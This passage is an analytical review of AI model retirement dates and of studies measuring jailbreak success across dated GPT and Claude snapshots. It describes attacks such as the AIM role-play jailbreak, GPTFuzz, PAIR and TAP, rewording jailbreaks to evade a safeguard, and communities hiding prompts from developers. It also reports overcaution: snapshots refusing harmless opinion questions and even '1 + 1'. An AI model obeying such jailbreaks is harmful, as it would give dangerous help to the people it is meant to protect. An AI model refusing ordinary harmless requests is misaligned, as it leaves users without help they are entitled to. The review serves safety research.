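| claude-1.0 | March 2023 | 6 November 2024 | 20 | No |
| claude-2.0 | July 2023 | 21 July 2025 | 24 | No |
| claude-2.1 | November 2023 | 21 July 2025 | 20 | No |
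| claude-3-opus-20240229 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 | Yes, on request or with a paid Claude account |
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | 20 June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 16 | No |
| claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 | No |
| text-bison and chat-bison (PaLM 2) | May 2023 | 21 April 2025 | 23 | No |
| gemini-1.5-pro-001 | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 | No |

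OpenAI set 2026 shutdown dates for most of its older models. It shut down gpt-4-0314 and two GPT-4 previews in March. It scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for 28 September, and gpt-4-0613, GPT-4 Turbo, the first GPT-4o, the last GPT-3.5 snapshot and several reasoning models for 23 October. In mid-November OpenAI no longer listed any of the models scheduled for September and October as upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule but doesn't directly confirm it. The undated names gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 were due to be retired on the same day as the snapshots they pointed to, so old test scripts that use those names should now fail instead of reaching a newer model.

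Until the October shutdown, a researcher could still have run a 2026 attack on gpt-4-0613, a real 2023 model, to fill the missing cell in a grid like the invented one. For attacks published since then, outsiders have no ordinary way to test any of the closed 2023 models in the table.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on 14 January 2027. This 92-day notice was about half the six months that OpenAI promises for generally available models, so a team that had planned on six months would have lost about three months of testing time. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it did not state in its list whether either applied here.

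If OpenAI keeps to these dates, Opus 3 will be the only model in the table that outsiders can normally query from its developer after 14 January. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed the models that would survive the shutdowns announced by July. OpenAI has since scheduled some of those for shutdown in January, which would leave GPT-5.1, from November 2025, as the oldest general-purpose text model on its API. In early December 2026, a researcher can still compare OpenAI models released over about 29 months, starting with GPT-4o mini from July 2024. That range drops to about 14 months in mid-January.

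### Errors in the official dates

Shutdown dates on official pages are sometimes wrong or ambiguous. OpenAI's April 2026 notice gave gpt-4-1106-preview a shutdown date of 23 October, although OpenAI had already listed its shutdown for 26 March. The table uses the March date because a user in *Deprecation notice* reported that the model was already unavailable when the April notice came out. OpenAI also recorded a text-to-speech snapshot, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, as shut down in July 2026, but in November listed it as due to shut down in January 2027.

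Google's shutdown date of 2 December 2025 for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 is also misleading, because Google had redirected that name to a newer version almost seven months earlier.

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by sending a test request. OpenAI's API can also return a model's shutdown date. Microsoft offers something similar on Azure, but it uses the word "Deprecated" inconsistently. In the documentation, a deprecated model still works for existing customers, while in the API it no longer works at all.

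### How long a model stays available

The 14 OpenAI models in the table have a median lifetime of 27 months, with a range of 15 to 40. The eight Claude and Google entries have a median of 20 months, with a range of 12 to 24. These medians depend on which models the table includes, and they do not show a shift towards shorter lifetimes that has occurred over time.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each lasted 12 to 14 months. Anthropic has retired every Claude model it released before October 2025, so these lifetimes don't look short merely because longer-lived models are still in service. Google kept both dated versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro on its cloud platform for exactly one year. OpenAI's newer models also have shorter lifetimes than most of its older ones, with 16 months for GPT-5 compared with 36 and 40 for the first two GPT-4 snapshots.

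If a model is available for 12 months, researchers can only test it beside newer models released in that time. For example, Google retired gemini-1.5-pro-001 on 24 May 2025 and released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, so the two were never available together on Google Cloud. A researcher could have used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro or the later snapshot of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but either choice would have changed what the comparison measured.

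Anthropic announces in advance the earliest date it might retire a model, usually a year after release. It won't retire Opus 4.8 before 28 May 2027, Fable 5 before 9 June 2027 or Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027. Other teams therefore have until at least late May 2027 to repeat the red-team study that compared the three.

Researchers may not be able to repeat every older test in the same way. Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related sampling settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Earlier API versions still accept these settings for older Claude models, but reject any value other than the default for Claude 4.7 and later. A test run on an old Claude model at temperature zero therefore can't be repeated on a new one. A fair comparison has to run both models at the default, with more tries per request because the replies vary more.

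### Removal from an app, from the API, and from storage

People use "retired" for three different events, with different consequences for testing. A company can remove a model from its chat product but keep it in the API. One user in *Deprecation notice* complained about losing GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT, but OpenAI plans to keep it in the API until 1 April 2027. Researchers can still test the model there, but without the hidden instructions and filters that ChatGPT applied to it.

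Removing a model from the API stops most outside research on it, even though the developer may still have the weights. OpenAI lets some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so it must keep at least some retired models in working order. It asks interested customers to contact its sales team. This could in principle preserve the exact snapshot a researcher needs, but hardware reserved for one customer is probably beyond most academic budgets.

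Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, can remain available after the originals are retired. Microsoft plans to serve fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o until October 2027, well after OpenAI's shutdown of the base model. These versions are poor substitutes for the original in a jailbreak test because the extra training may have changed how often the model refuses.

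If a developer deletes a retired model's weights, the model can never be tested again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and from then on of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also acknowledged that retirement restricts research on past models, especially comparisons with newer ones. OpenAI and Google make no comparable promise in their retirement policies. Google describes retired models as permanently deactivated, which does not make clear whether it keeps the weights.

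Anthropic's promise allows the company to try a new attack on Claude 2, but it does not let outside researchers run tests, so they would have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result. The promise also does not cover the rest of the served system, so a reopened Claude 2 might run behind Anthropic's current classifiers.

Opus 3 is the exception because, after retiring it on 5 January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paid users of its chat product and, on request, through the API. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intended to grant API access liberally. It chose Opus 3 because users and researchers found the model's character unusually compelling, and it did not commit to doing the same for other models.

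An outsider can therefore probably run a current attack on Opus 3, a model from early 2024. The API is much better for this than the chat product, which gives a tester less control over the hidden instructions and makes it hard to send hundreds of prompts. But Anthropic hasn't said whether it would approve an applicant who wants to jailbreak the model. A single surviving model also allows a comparison only between Opus 3 and its successors, which can't show how resistance changed across the industry, or even across Anthropic's cheaper models.

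Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but it has given no date.

### The case for retirement, and the replies

OpenAI said that usage of some of the models in its 2026 shutdowns was declining, but its main reasons were that the shutdowns would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. In *Deprecation notice*, one user answered that removing models people had depended on for years does the opposite. OpenAI and the user seem to mean different things by reliability. A company that runs fewer models can keep each one working better, while a customer or researcher may care mostly that the same model gives the same kind of answers next year.

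Safety is a second reason for retiring models, though developers state it only briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their retirement lists by explaining that they retire older models as safer and more capable ones arrive. The argument has some force, because if an old model is easier to jailbreak, people seeking harmful help can choose it for as long as it is available. The risk depends on what the old model can do, since a weak model that complies may offer little useful help.

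But researchers would need the old models to check the claim that newer models are safer. Developers can test it internally before a shutdown, but outsiders can't test it afterwards. The safety argument is also a stronger reason to end public sale than to end all access. The Codex programme and the arrangement for Opus 3 show that a developer can close a model to the general public and still let approved people use it.

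Anthropic's main reason for retiring models is cost. It says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number served, and that it currently has to retire old models to make room for new ones. This is plausible for a service that must answer at any time, because a large model occupies expensive chips even when few people use it.

Cost is a weaker argument against occasional access than against continuous access. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise to keep the weights but also wanted practical ways to preserve some form of access. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter proposed restarting old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost almost as much as running them continuously. The first replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users,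 so running a model once a month would take negligible computing power unless reinstalling the software it depends on proved difficult.

Neither commenter had figures from Anthropic, but a rough calculation supports the first on computing costs. A model run for one week every quarter would use its chips for four weeks a year, or about 8% of the time, and researchers could save new attacks for those weeks. The cost of the software work is harder to estimate. Engineers would have to keep old inference code working on newer hardware, or adapt the model to newer code and then check that its refusals had not changed.

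## Experiments that ran the same jailbreaks on several dated snapshots

While a developer keeps two dated snapshots on its API, a researcher can send both the same jailbreaks on the same day and score the replies with the same judge. This controls for most of what differs between papers published years apart. Researchers have mostly done this with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI kept several snapshots of each model available at once.

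### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known comparison, Chen and colleagues tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compiled 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and sent each one plainly and then inside AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), a role-play jailbreak in which the model is asked to play an amoral chatbot. AIM had the most user votes on a large public website of ChatGPT jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues left the hidden instructions at their default, set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce randomness, and labelled all the replies by hand because they thought direct answers were hard to detect automatically.

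The table gives the share of questions that got a direct answer. The last column, calculated from those shares with Fisher's exact test, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two snapshots really had the same answer rate.

| Model and prompt | March snapshot | June snapshot | Change in points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AIM | 78% | 31% | −47 | Below 0.001 |
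| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% | −16 | 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 with AIM | 100% | 96% | −4 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% | +6 | 0.10 |

Both GPT-4 changes exceed sampling error. The 95% interval for the fall in its answer rate under AIM runs from about 35 to 59 points, so the June snapshot was clearly harder to jailbreak with this prompt. AIM raised the answer rate above the baseline by 26 points in June, compared with 57 in March. The two GPT-3.5 changes could be due to chance.

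Fisher's test treats the two sets of replies as separate samples, but each snapshot received the same 100 questions, and a test that pairs the replies can detect smaller changes. Pairing makes no difference for GPT-3.5 under AIM. The March snapshot answered every question and the June snapshot refused four. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. For GPT-3.5 without the jailbreak, the result depends on which questions changed. The probability is 0.03 if the June snapshot answered both of the questions that the March snapshot had answered, and 0.11 if it refused both. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and replies, so readers can check which questions changed. The GPT-4 changes exceed sampling error whichever questions changed.

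These calculations account only for chance, not for whether AIM is a fair sample of jailbreaks, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. AIM was the most popular jailbreak on a public website, so OpenAI could easily have found it, and it had three months to train against it. Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4 in June. If OpenAI did prepare GPT-4 for AIM in particular, it either did not do the same for GPT-3.5 or did not succeed, since AIM still worked on GPT-3.5 for 96 of 100 questions.

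The months in the table are the dates of the snapshots. When Chen and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's API offered both versions of each model under separate names, so their study shows a change from one named version to the next. It is not evidence of silent updates within a version, although people have often cited it as such. Only users of the alias gpt-4 got the new behaviour under an unchanged name.

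For 1,506 public opinion questions, Chen and colleagues compared the changes between snapshots with the variation within each snapshot. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When they ran the same snapshot twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. They report no such repeat for the sensitive questions, so it is unclear how many of GPT-3.5's changes on those questions came from randomness in a single reply.

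A small change in a total can also result from many individual changes that partly offset each other. GPT-4's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by only about four points between the snapshots, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Two snapshots with equal ASRs may likewise fail on different requests, which the totals alone would not show.

### Changed behaviour and changed ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour but did not show a loss of capability, though many readers had taken it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that developers never repeat it for the same model. Fine-tuning comes later, is cheaper, and largely determines which of those capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. Developers fine-tune regularly,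 so a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its capabilities stay about the same.

Their main example was a test of whether the models could recognise prime numbers. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that the March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "not prime". Neither snapshot did the arithmetic, so the apparent collapse in ability was a change in the default guess.

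Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes of their own and still found that GPT-4's accuracy fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of numbers probably explains much of their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, which includes many even numbers and multiples of five.

In the coding test, the result depended more clearly on the scoring rule. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. In the later version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%.

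The objection applies differently to refusals, because refusing is itself a behaviour. A study of jailbreaks is therefore right to measure behaviour, and GPT-4's fall from 78% to 31% is a real change in what people could get from it with AIM. But fine-tuning a model to refuse does not remove what it learned in pre-training. Narayanan and Kapoor later summarized their finding as that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the same capability. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a reworded attack might recover much of what AIM lost.

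A test made up only of forbidden requests gives a high score to a model that refuses everything, just as a test made up only of primes gives a high score to a model that always guesses "prime". GPT-4 became more reluctant to answer in general. It answered 97.6% of the public opinion questions in March and 22.1% in June, often explaining that as an AI it had no personal opinions. This broader reluctance, which also makes the model less useful on harmless questions, may explain some of its lower answer rate on sensitive questions.

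Another possibility is that the June snapshot followed instructions less closely. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put a yes or no answer in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, partly because it capitalised the answer. When they told it not to apologise or mention being an AI while answering the sensitive questions, compliance fell from 74% to 19%. A role-play jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a model that ignores more instructions may resist it without having become better at recognising harm. Testing whether the June snapshot also dropped the AIM role when the question was harmless could separate the two explanations. If it did, weaker instruction following would explain at least part of its lower ASR. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

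James Zou, who co-wrote the study, was more cautious than many of its readers. He told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### Ten GPT snapshots and three automated attacks

Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to ten snapshots released between June 2023 and November 2024. They use "upgrade" for a significant change of version, such as the move from gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and "update" for a smaller change within a version. They ran jailbreak tests only for upgrades. For updates, they ran weekly tests on classification tasks.

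They used three automated attacks, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, in which a program writes and revises the prompts. GPT-4 served as the judge. They set the temperature to zero, ran each test three times and computed three scores:

- The clean test score (CTS) is the share of forbidden questions that the model refuses with no attack.
- The robust test score (RTS) is the share it refuses under attack.
- The performance drop rate (PDR) is the fall from one to the other as a share of the first, (CTS − RTS) / CTS.

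Subtracting CTS from 100% gives the baseline answer rate, and subtracting RTS gives the ASR. The table shows their results in that form.

| Snapshot | Baseline answer rate | ASR, GPTFuzz | ASR, PAIR | ASR, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 28.7% | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.0% | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 2.5% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| gpt-4-0613 | 46.3% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
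| gpt-4-1106-preview | 8.8% | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 15.0% | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 30.6% | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 46.3% | 78.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 31.9% | 54.4% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 28.1% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 65.0% |

Among the GPT-3.5 snapshots, the one from November 2023 resisted all three attacks best, and the January 2024 snapshot did worse on each. Under PAIR and TAP, the January snapshot was about as easy to jailbreak as the one from June 2023. A study that compared only two of these snapshots could have reported clear progress (June to November) or a decline (November to January).

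Some of these differences are small. Liu and colleagues give standard deviations of at most about four points, but those cover only the variation between three runs on the same questions, not the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/160, which implies a set of 160 questions. If we treat each snapshot's replies as a separate sample, two ASRs in the middle of the range must then differ by about 11 points for the difference to exceed sampling error. GPT-3.5's rise from 43.8% to 75.0% under GPTFuzz is well above that threshold. Its 13-point rise under PAIR is also above it, while its 10-point rise under TAP is borderline.

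GPT-4 became more resistant to jailbreaks through January 2024, but with the April 2024 snapshot, GPTFuzz's success rate rose from 46.3% to 86.3%. The smaller rises under PAIR and TAP are within sampling error. Averaging the three attacks would have obscured this difference. GPT-4o's resistance improved or held level with each new snapshot, which Liu and colleagues find unsurprising because jailbreaks were such a prominent topic by 2024.

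The last GPT-4o snapshot, from November 2024, was considerably easier to jailbreak with PAIR and TAP than gpt-4-0613, which is 17 months older. Its ASR was 77.5% under PAIR and 65.0% under TAP, compared with 50.0% and 37.5% for gpt-4-0613. This gap remained even though OpenAI had improved GPT-4o since its release, so progress within a model family may partly make up for a weaker start.

How much can be concluded from these differences depends on how the prompts were made. Liu and colleagues describe building a set of jailbreak prompts and testing it on different versions, but they also describe a program that refines prompts using the target model's replies. It is therefore unclear whether each snapshot was tested with prompts developed against it. If the prompts were developed against only one model, some of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may reflect how well they transferred to the other.

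The drop rate can mislead when the baseline changes. The June 2023 and January 2024 snapshots of GPT-3.5 had the same ASR under TAP, 71.3%, but their PDRs were 0.60 and 0.71. The later snapshot scored worse only because it refused more of the plain questions, so its refusal rate dropped more under attack. For gpt-4-0613, the PDR under TAP is −0.16, which is negative because the model refused more often under attack than without one. That is the best PDR under TAP among the four GPT-4 snapshots, even though the model's ASR, 37.5%, is the highest. Liu and colleagues note that low drop rates like this one come mainly from low refusal rates. Reporting the ASR and the baseline answer rate separately avoids the problem.

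Answer rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues measured a baseline answer rate of 5% for the dated snapshot gpt-4-0613, while Liu and colleagues measured 46.3% for the same snapshot. The two studies used different questions and judges.

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 was the most resistant of the three to jailbreaks but the worst at ordinary classification. Its accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive or negative was 0.189, compared with 0.874 for the June snapshot and 0.742 for the January one. Liu and colleagues found that its replies often did not follow the required answer format. They suspect that safety systems OpenAI introduced that month caused the poor performance, and an experiment in which they gave an open-weight model extra safety training produced results consistent with that explanation.

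As with GPT-4 in June 2023, the snapshot that resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor also followed ordinary instructions less well. Two cases don't establish a rule, and they don't show whether the snapshots resisted jailbreaks because they ignored instructions, or whether safety training weakened instruction following as a side effect. They do suggest that snapshot comparisons should include a harmless task. If OpenAI restored instruction following in January 2024 because customers needed it, that change may also have made the jailbreaks work again.

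### Why fixed attacks can overstate progress

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) tested jailbreaks on the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5. The attack success rate of hand-written jailbreaks fell from 77.2% to 66.1% and then 51.3%, while that of an attack regenerated for each snapshot stayed above 80%.

Both series are accurate, but they describe different attackers. The fall in the first suggests that OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 much safer in eight months against people who copy jailbreaks from websites, who may well be the majority. It is much weaker evidence about determined attackers, and the second series suggests that someone willing to write new prompts had lost little or nothing.

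Developers' patches are one reason for the difference, and the way researchers obtain their prompts is another. People share jailbreaks that worked on the models available at the time, so a public collection is already selected for success on the older model. The carry-over rate of about 0.61 between identically trained models, mentioned earlier, suggests how large this effect could be. Suppose a team collects prompts that all work on one model and tries them on a second, identically trained model that is just as easy to jailbreak. At that rate, the ASR would fall from 100% to about 61%. If the second model had a later release date, the team might report a 39-point improvement even though resistance hadn't changed. The bias runs the other way if the prompts were developed on the newer model.

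A newer snapshot may be more resistant even if ASR stays high under a regenerated attack. The attack may need more attempts to succeed, but ASR can barely reflect that difference when it is already near the top of its scale. In that range, the cost or number of attempts per success would be a more sensitive measure.

### Comparisons of releases from 2025 and 2026

Recent side-by-side studies compare successive releases with different names more often than dated snapshots of one model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes closest to a snapshot comparison. In July 2026 they tested flagship models on weapons-related and cyberattack requests, using 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from known techniques and 500 assembled with expert guidance. They also tested earlier versions of some of the models. They counted "universal"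 jailbreaks, those with an attack success rate above 75% in at least one of five risk areas.

Between xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 to zero. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many or more, and random search found more overall. In total, 385 of the 500 expert-guided jailbreaks were universal on Grok 4.5. xAI had apparently strengthened only its safeguards for biology, so a test limited to that area would have made the newer model look far more secure than it was.

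The same tests could not distinguish older from newer models at Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero successes in 1,000 random jailbreaks is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.4%, so one of these models could still be several times easier to jailbreak than its successor. The 75% threshold hides further differences, because a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests counts as a failure. The red-team study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 found a difference between those two models, but it used attacks that searched and revised, and it counted every successful attempt.

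Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, leaving them for a later version of their standard. They reworded the prompts for most published techniques because they expected the exact public prompts to work less well once developers had patched against them. This makes the test fairer to older models, whose developers had less time to patch, though a newer model may still have been trained against the underlying technique.

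*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, made a broader comparison by testing ten models released from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average attack success rates, about 17% each, which the survey calls a qualitative leap. Some multi-turn and combined attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The test questions came from HarmBench, a public benchmark, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The survey's team ran two further experiments to examine this.

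The improvement is hard to attribute to release date alone, because several of the older models are small open-weight ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while most of the newer ones are much larger and come from other developers. The survey also gives the full dated name for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo without a date, so it is unclear which snapshot that alias pointed to.

Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing only two model families, and they also found that ASR fell with release date across their grid of attacks and models. But they used 60 questions, ten in each of six categories. With 60 replies per cell, two ASRs near 50% have to differ by about 18 points before the gap exceeds sampling error. The overall trend pools many cells, so it is better supported than any single comparison between neighbouring releases.

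### What the design can do while snapshots coexist

Testing two snapshots on the same day also helps control for later changes to filters. If the developer has put a new filter in front of both snapshots, it affects both results, so the older model does not seem stronger merely because it was tested later.

A shared filter can still distort the comparison. If it blocks a jailbreak completely, both ASRs fall to zero, which hides any difference between the models. If OpenAI added a filter to both GPT-4 snapshots before Chen and colleagues ran their tests, 78% would be an underestimate of how often AIM worked in March.

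For 33 months, until OpenAI shut down the March snapshot of GPT-4, anyone with access to both the March and June versions could have run newer attacks on them to see whether the June version's advantage extended beyond AIM. Rescoring the replies that Chen and colleagues saved could still correct a labelling mistake, but it can't show how the two versions would have responded to other attacks.

Only two of the ten snapshots that Liu and colleagues tested are still available: the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o. Until the January shutdown, a team could develop attacks separately against each version and test whether GPT-4o's improvement between the two holds up against attacks that neither was trained to resist.

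## Repeated tests of deployed models and signs of undocumented safety patches

When a jailbreak stops working, an outside researcher sees only a refusal, which doesn't show whether the developer retrained the model, put a filter in front of it or pointed the model's name at another snapshot. Three studies of OpenAI's models each repeated their tests on several snapshots or dates and inferred what had changed. Michael Backes and Yang Zhang co-wrote all three, so the studies may share assumptions, but they used different prompts and tasks.

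### Public jailbreaks on three GPT-3.5 snapshots

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similar prompts into 131 "communities", 11 of which contained at least nine prompts. From each of these 11, they took the earliest prompt, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random, for a fixed set of 55 prompts.

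The questions covered 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions on each topic, 390 in total, and the team checked them by hand. The team sent every question five times inside each of the 55 jailbreaks, for a total of 107,250 requests (390 × 55 × 5), and also sent each question without a jailbreak. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the topic was a failure.

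This test covered the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, as did a smaller test of 129 jailbreaks from the less common communities.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Baseline answer rate | ASR, 55 widely shared jailbreaks | ASR, 129 less common jailbreaks | ASR, most effective of the 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (0301) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 (0613) | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% | 99.7% |
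| November 2023 (1106) | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% | 47.7% |

Between March and June, the average attack success rate of the widely shared jailbreaks fell by only 1.4 percentage points. That would be about seven standard errors if every reply were an independent trial. But the replies come from just 55 prompts and 390 questions, so they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general than that many independent trials would be.

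The drop in success rates in November is far too large to be sampling error. On the March snapshot, 37 of the 55 jailbreaks worked more than 80% of the time. On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 worked less than 10% of the time.

The less common jailbreaks held up slightly better. Suppose the November snapshot blocked a share c of the attacked requests and otherwise behaved like the June snapshot. Then

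November ASR = (1 − c) × June ASR

This gives a c of about 85% for the widely shared jailbreaks and 74% for the others. We would expect this difference if OpenAI had built its defence from the jailbreaks that were easiest to find.

Three of the 129 less common jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time in November, and two of those came from Discord, where users need an invitation. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking each other to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection. Three prompts are too few to show a pattern, but they fit the same explanation.

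The size of the fall also depends on which public jailbreaks a team picks. Takemoto's hand-written jailbreaks still worked 51.3% of the time on the November snapshot, about five times as often as the 55 jailbreaks here.

### The refusal of "1 + 1"

The 41% baseline answer rate for forbidden questions is an average over topics with very different rates. The March snapshot answered 97% of the plain questions about political lobbying and 80% of those asking for financial advice, but only 5% of those about illegal activity and under 1% of those about fraud. OpenAI's policy prohibited all four topics.

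The average baseline stayed the same in November, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 31 points below it, so a question was now much less likely to get an answer inside one of these jailbreaks than when asked plainly. If OpenAI had only made the model stricter about the questions themselves, the model should have refused more of the plain ones too.

Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions inside the jailbreaks that no longer worked. The November snapshot refused even to give the result of 1 + 1, presumably because of the jailbreak text around the question. They inferred that OpenAI may have added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Rewording the jailbreaks partly restored their success rate, which suggests that the safeguard depended on their wording.

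This clever test would be stronger with a control. Shen and colleagues do not report how many jailbreaks they tried it on, or whether the June snapshot answered the same sum. A jailbreak can cause a refusal for reasons unrelated to safety. In an earlier test, one jailbreak gave GPT-3.5 such a narrow role that it declined to write campaign emails, which it wrote when asked without the jailbreak. But the jailbreaks that failed in November included the most effective ones against earlier snapshots. Those snapshots answered almost every forbidden question inside these jailbreaks, so they would probably have answered a sum as well.

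The automated attacks that Liu and colleagues ran on the same snapshots provide some independent support. Between June and November, the success rate of GPTFuzz, which starts from human-written jailbreaks, fell by 42 points on GPT-3.5. The rates for PAIR and TAP, which don't need human-written jailbreaks, fell by 11 and 10 points. A safeguard that recognised familiar jailbreak texts would produce this pattern.

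Their baseline figures are harder to reconcile with the stable 41%. GPT-3.5's answer rate without an attack fell from 28.7% in June to zero in November. If the model had started refusing every forbidden question, the argument from a stable baseline would fail, and only the refusal of harmless questions would still suggest that the jailbreak text triggered the refusals.

The studies may conflict partly because they defined a plain question differently. Liu and colleagues placed a "clean" description before each question. When they discuss Alibaba's Qwen models, they treat a high refusal rate on these queries as evidence of defences against jailbreaks that circulate online. If the clean description was an ordinary hand-written jailbreak, the fall to zero would be the same effect that Shen and colleagues found. If it was a neutral instruction, the two studies disagree, and differences in questions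 and judges would have to explain a gap of over 40 points on one snapshot. Rerunning both sets of questions would have settled this, but OpenAI has since shut down the snapshot.

### Training, a filter or a hidden instruction

Even if OpenAI added a safeguard that reacted to jailbreak text, it could have done so through training, a filter or a hidden instruction.

If OpenAI had placed one filter in front of all its GPT-3.5 snapshots, it should have lowered the March and June results too. The March snapshot still had an average ASR of 68.5%, and Shen and colleagues must have run at least some of their jailbreaks on it after 6 November 2023, the date in the new snapshot's name. Their test included the latest prompt from each of the 11 communities, and in five of them that prompt dates from after 6 November.

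This isn't conclusive, because the paper doesn't give the date of each test, and the team could have run most of the older prompts on the older snapshots before November. But the simplest reading is that only the November snapshot had the safeguard, which could have come from training, a filter for that snapshot, or a hidden instruction attached to it.

Training is a plausible explanation because a new snapshot usually has new weights anyway, but the training would have to be narrow. Liu and colleagues further trained Qwen2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 general safety examples. PAIR's success rate fell from 83% to 14% and TAP's from 84% to 9%. The model's answer rate without an attack also fell, from 69% to 19%. General safety training should therefore have lowered GPT-3.5's baseline too, but Shen and colleagues found no such fall. Training GPT-3.5 to refuse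 a collection of known jailbreak texts, whatever the request, would fit their results better.

The November snapshot had poor accuracy on film reviews, and Qwen2's accuracy on the same task fell from 84% to 52% after the safety training. A filter that only looked for jailbreak texts would have let the reviews through, so something else about the snapshot must have changed. The cause could be the training that taught it to refuse jailbreaks or an unrelated change in the same release.

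A hidden instruction seems less likely. A model following an instruction such as "refuse requests to ignore your rules" would respond to the meaning of a prompt, which a reworded jailbreak mostly keeps. But models apply instructions unevenly, and a long instruction can also make ordinary tasks harder, so the evidence doesn't rule out a hidden instruction.

Liu and colleagues based their suspicion about OpenAI's new safety systems on an announcement of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose. OpenAI described the systems as a way to make these GPTs follow its usage policies, in addition to its existing protections against content such as fraud and hate speech. It could have used similar methods on the API snapshot released at the same time, but the announcement is weak evidence that it did.

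The raw replies could help show whether the November snapshot received narrow training or had a separate filter attached. A filter often returns an error code or the same refusal every time, while a trained model tends to vary its wording and refer to the request. Shen and colleagues released their data, so anyone whose copy includes the November replies could check. Until someone does, both explanations remain plausible.

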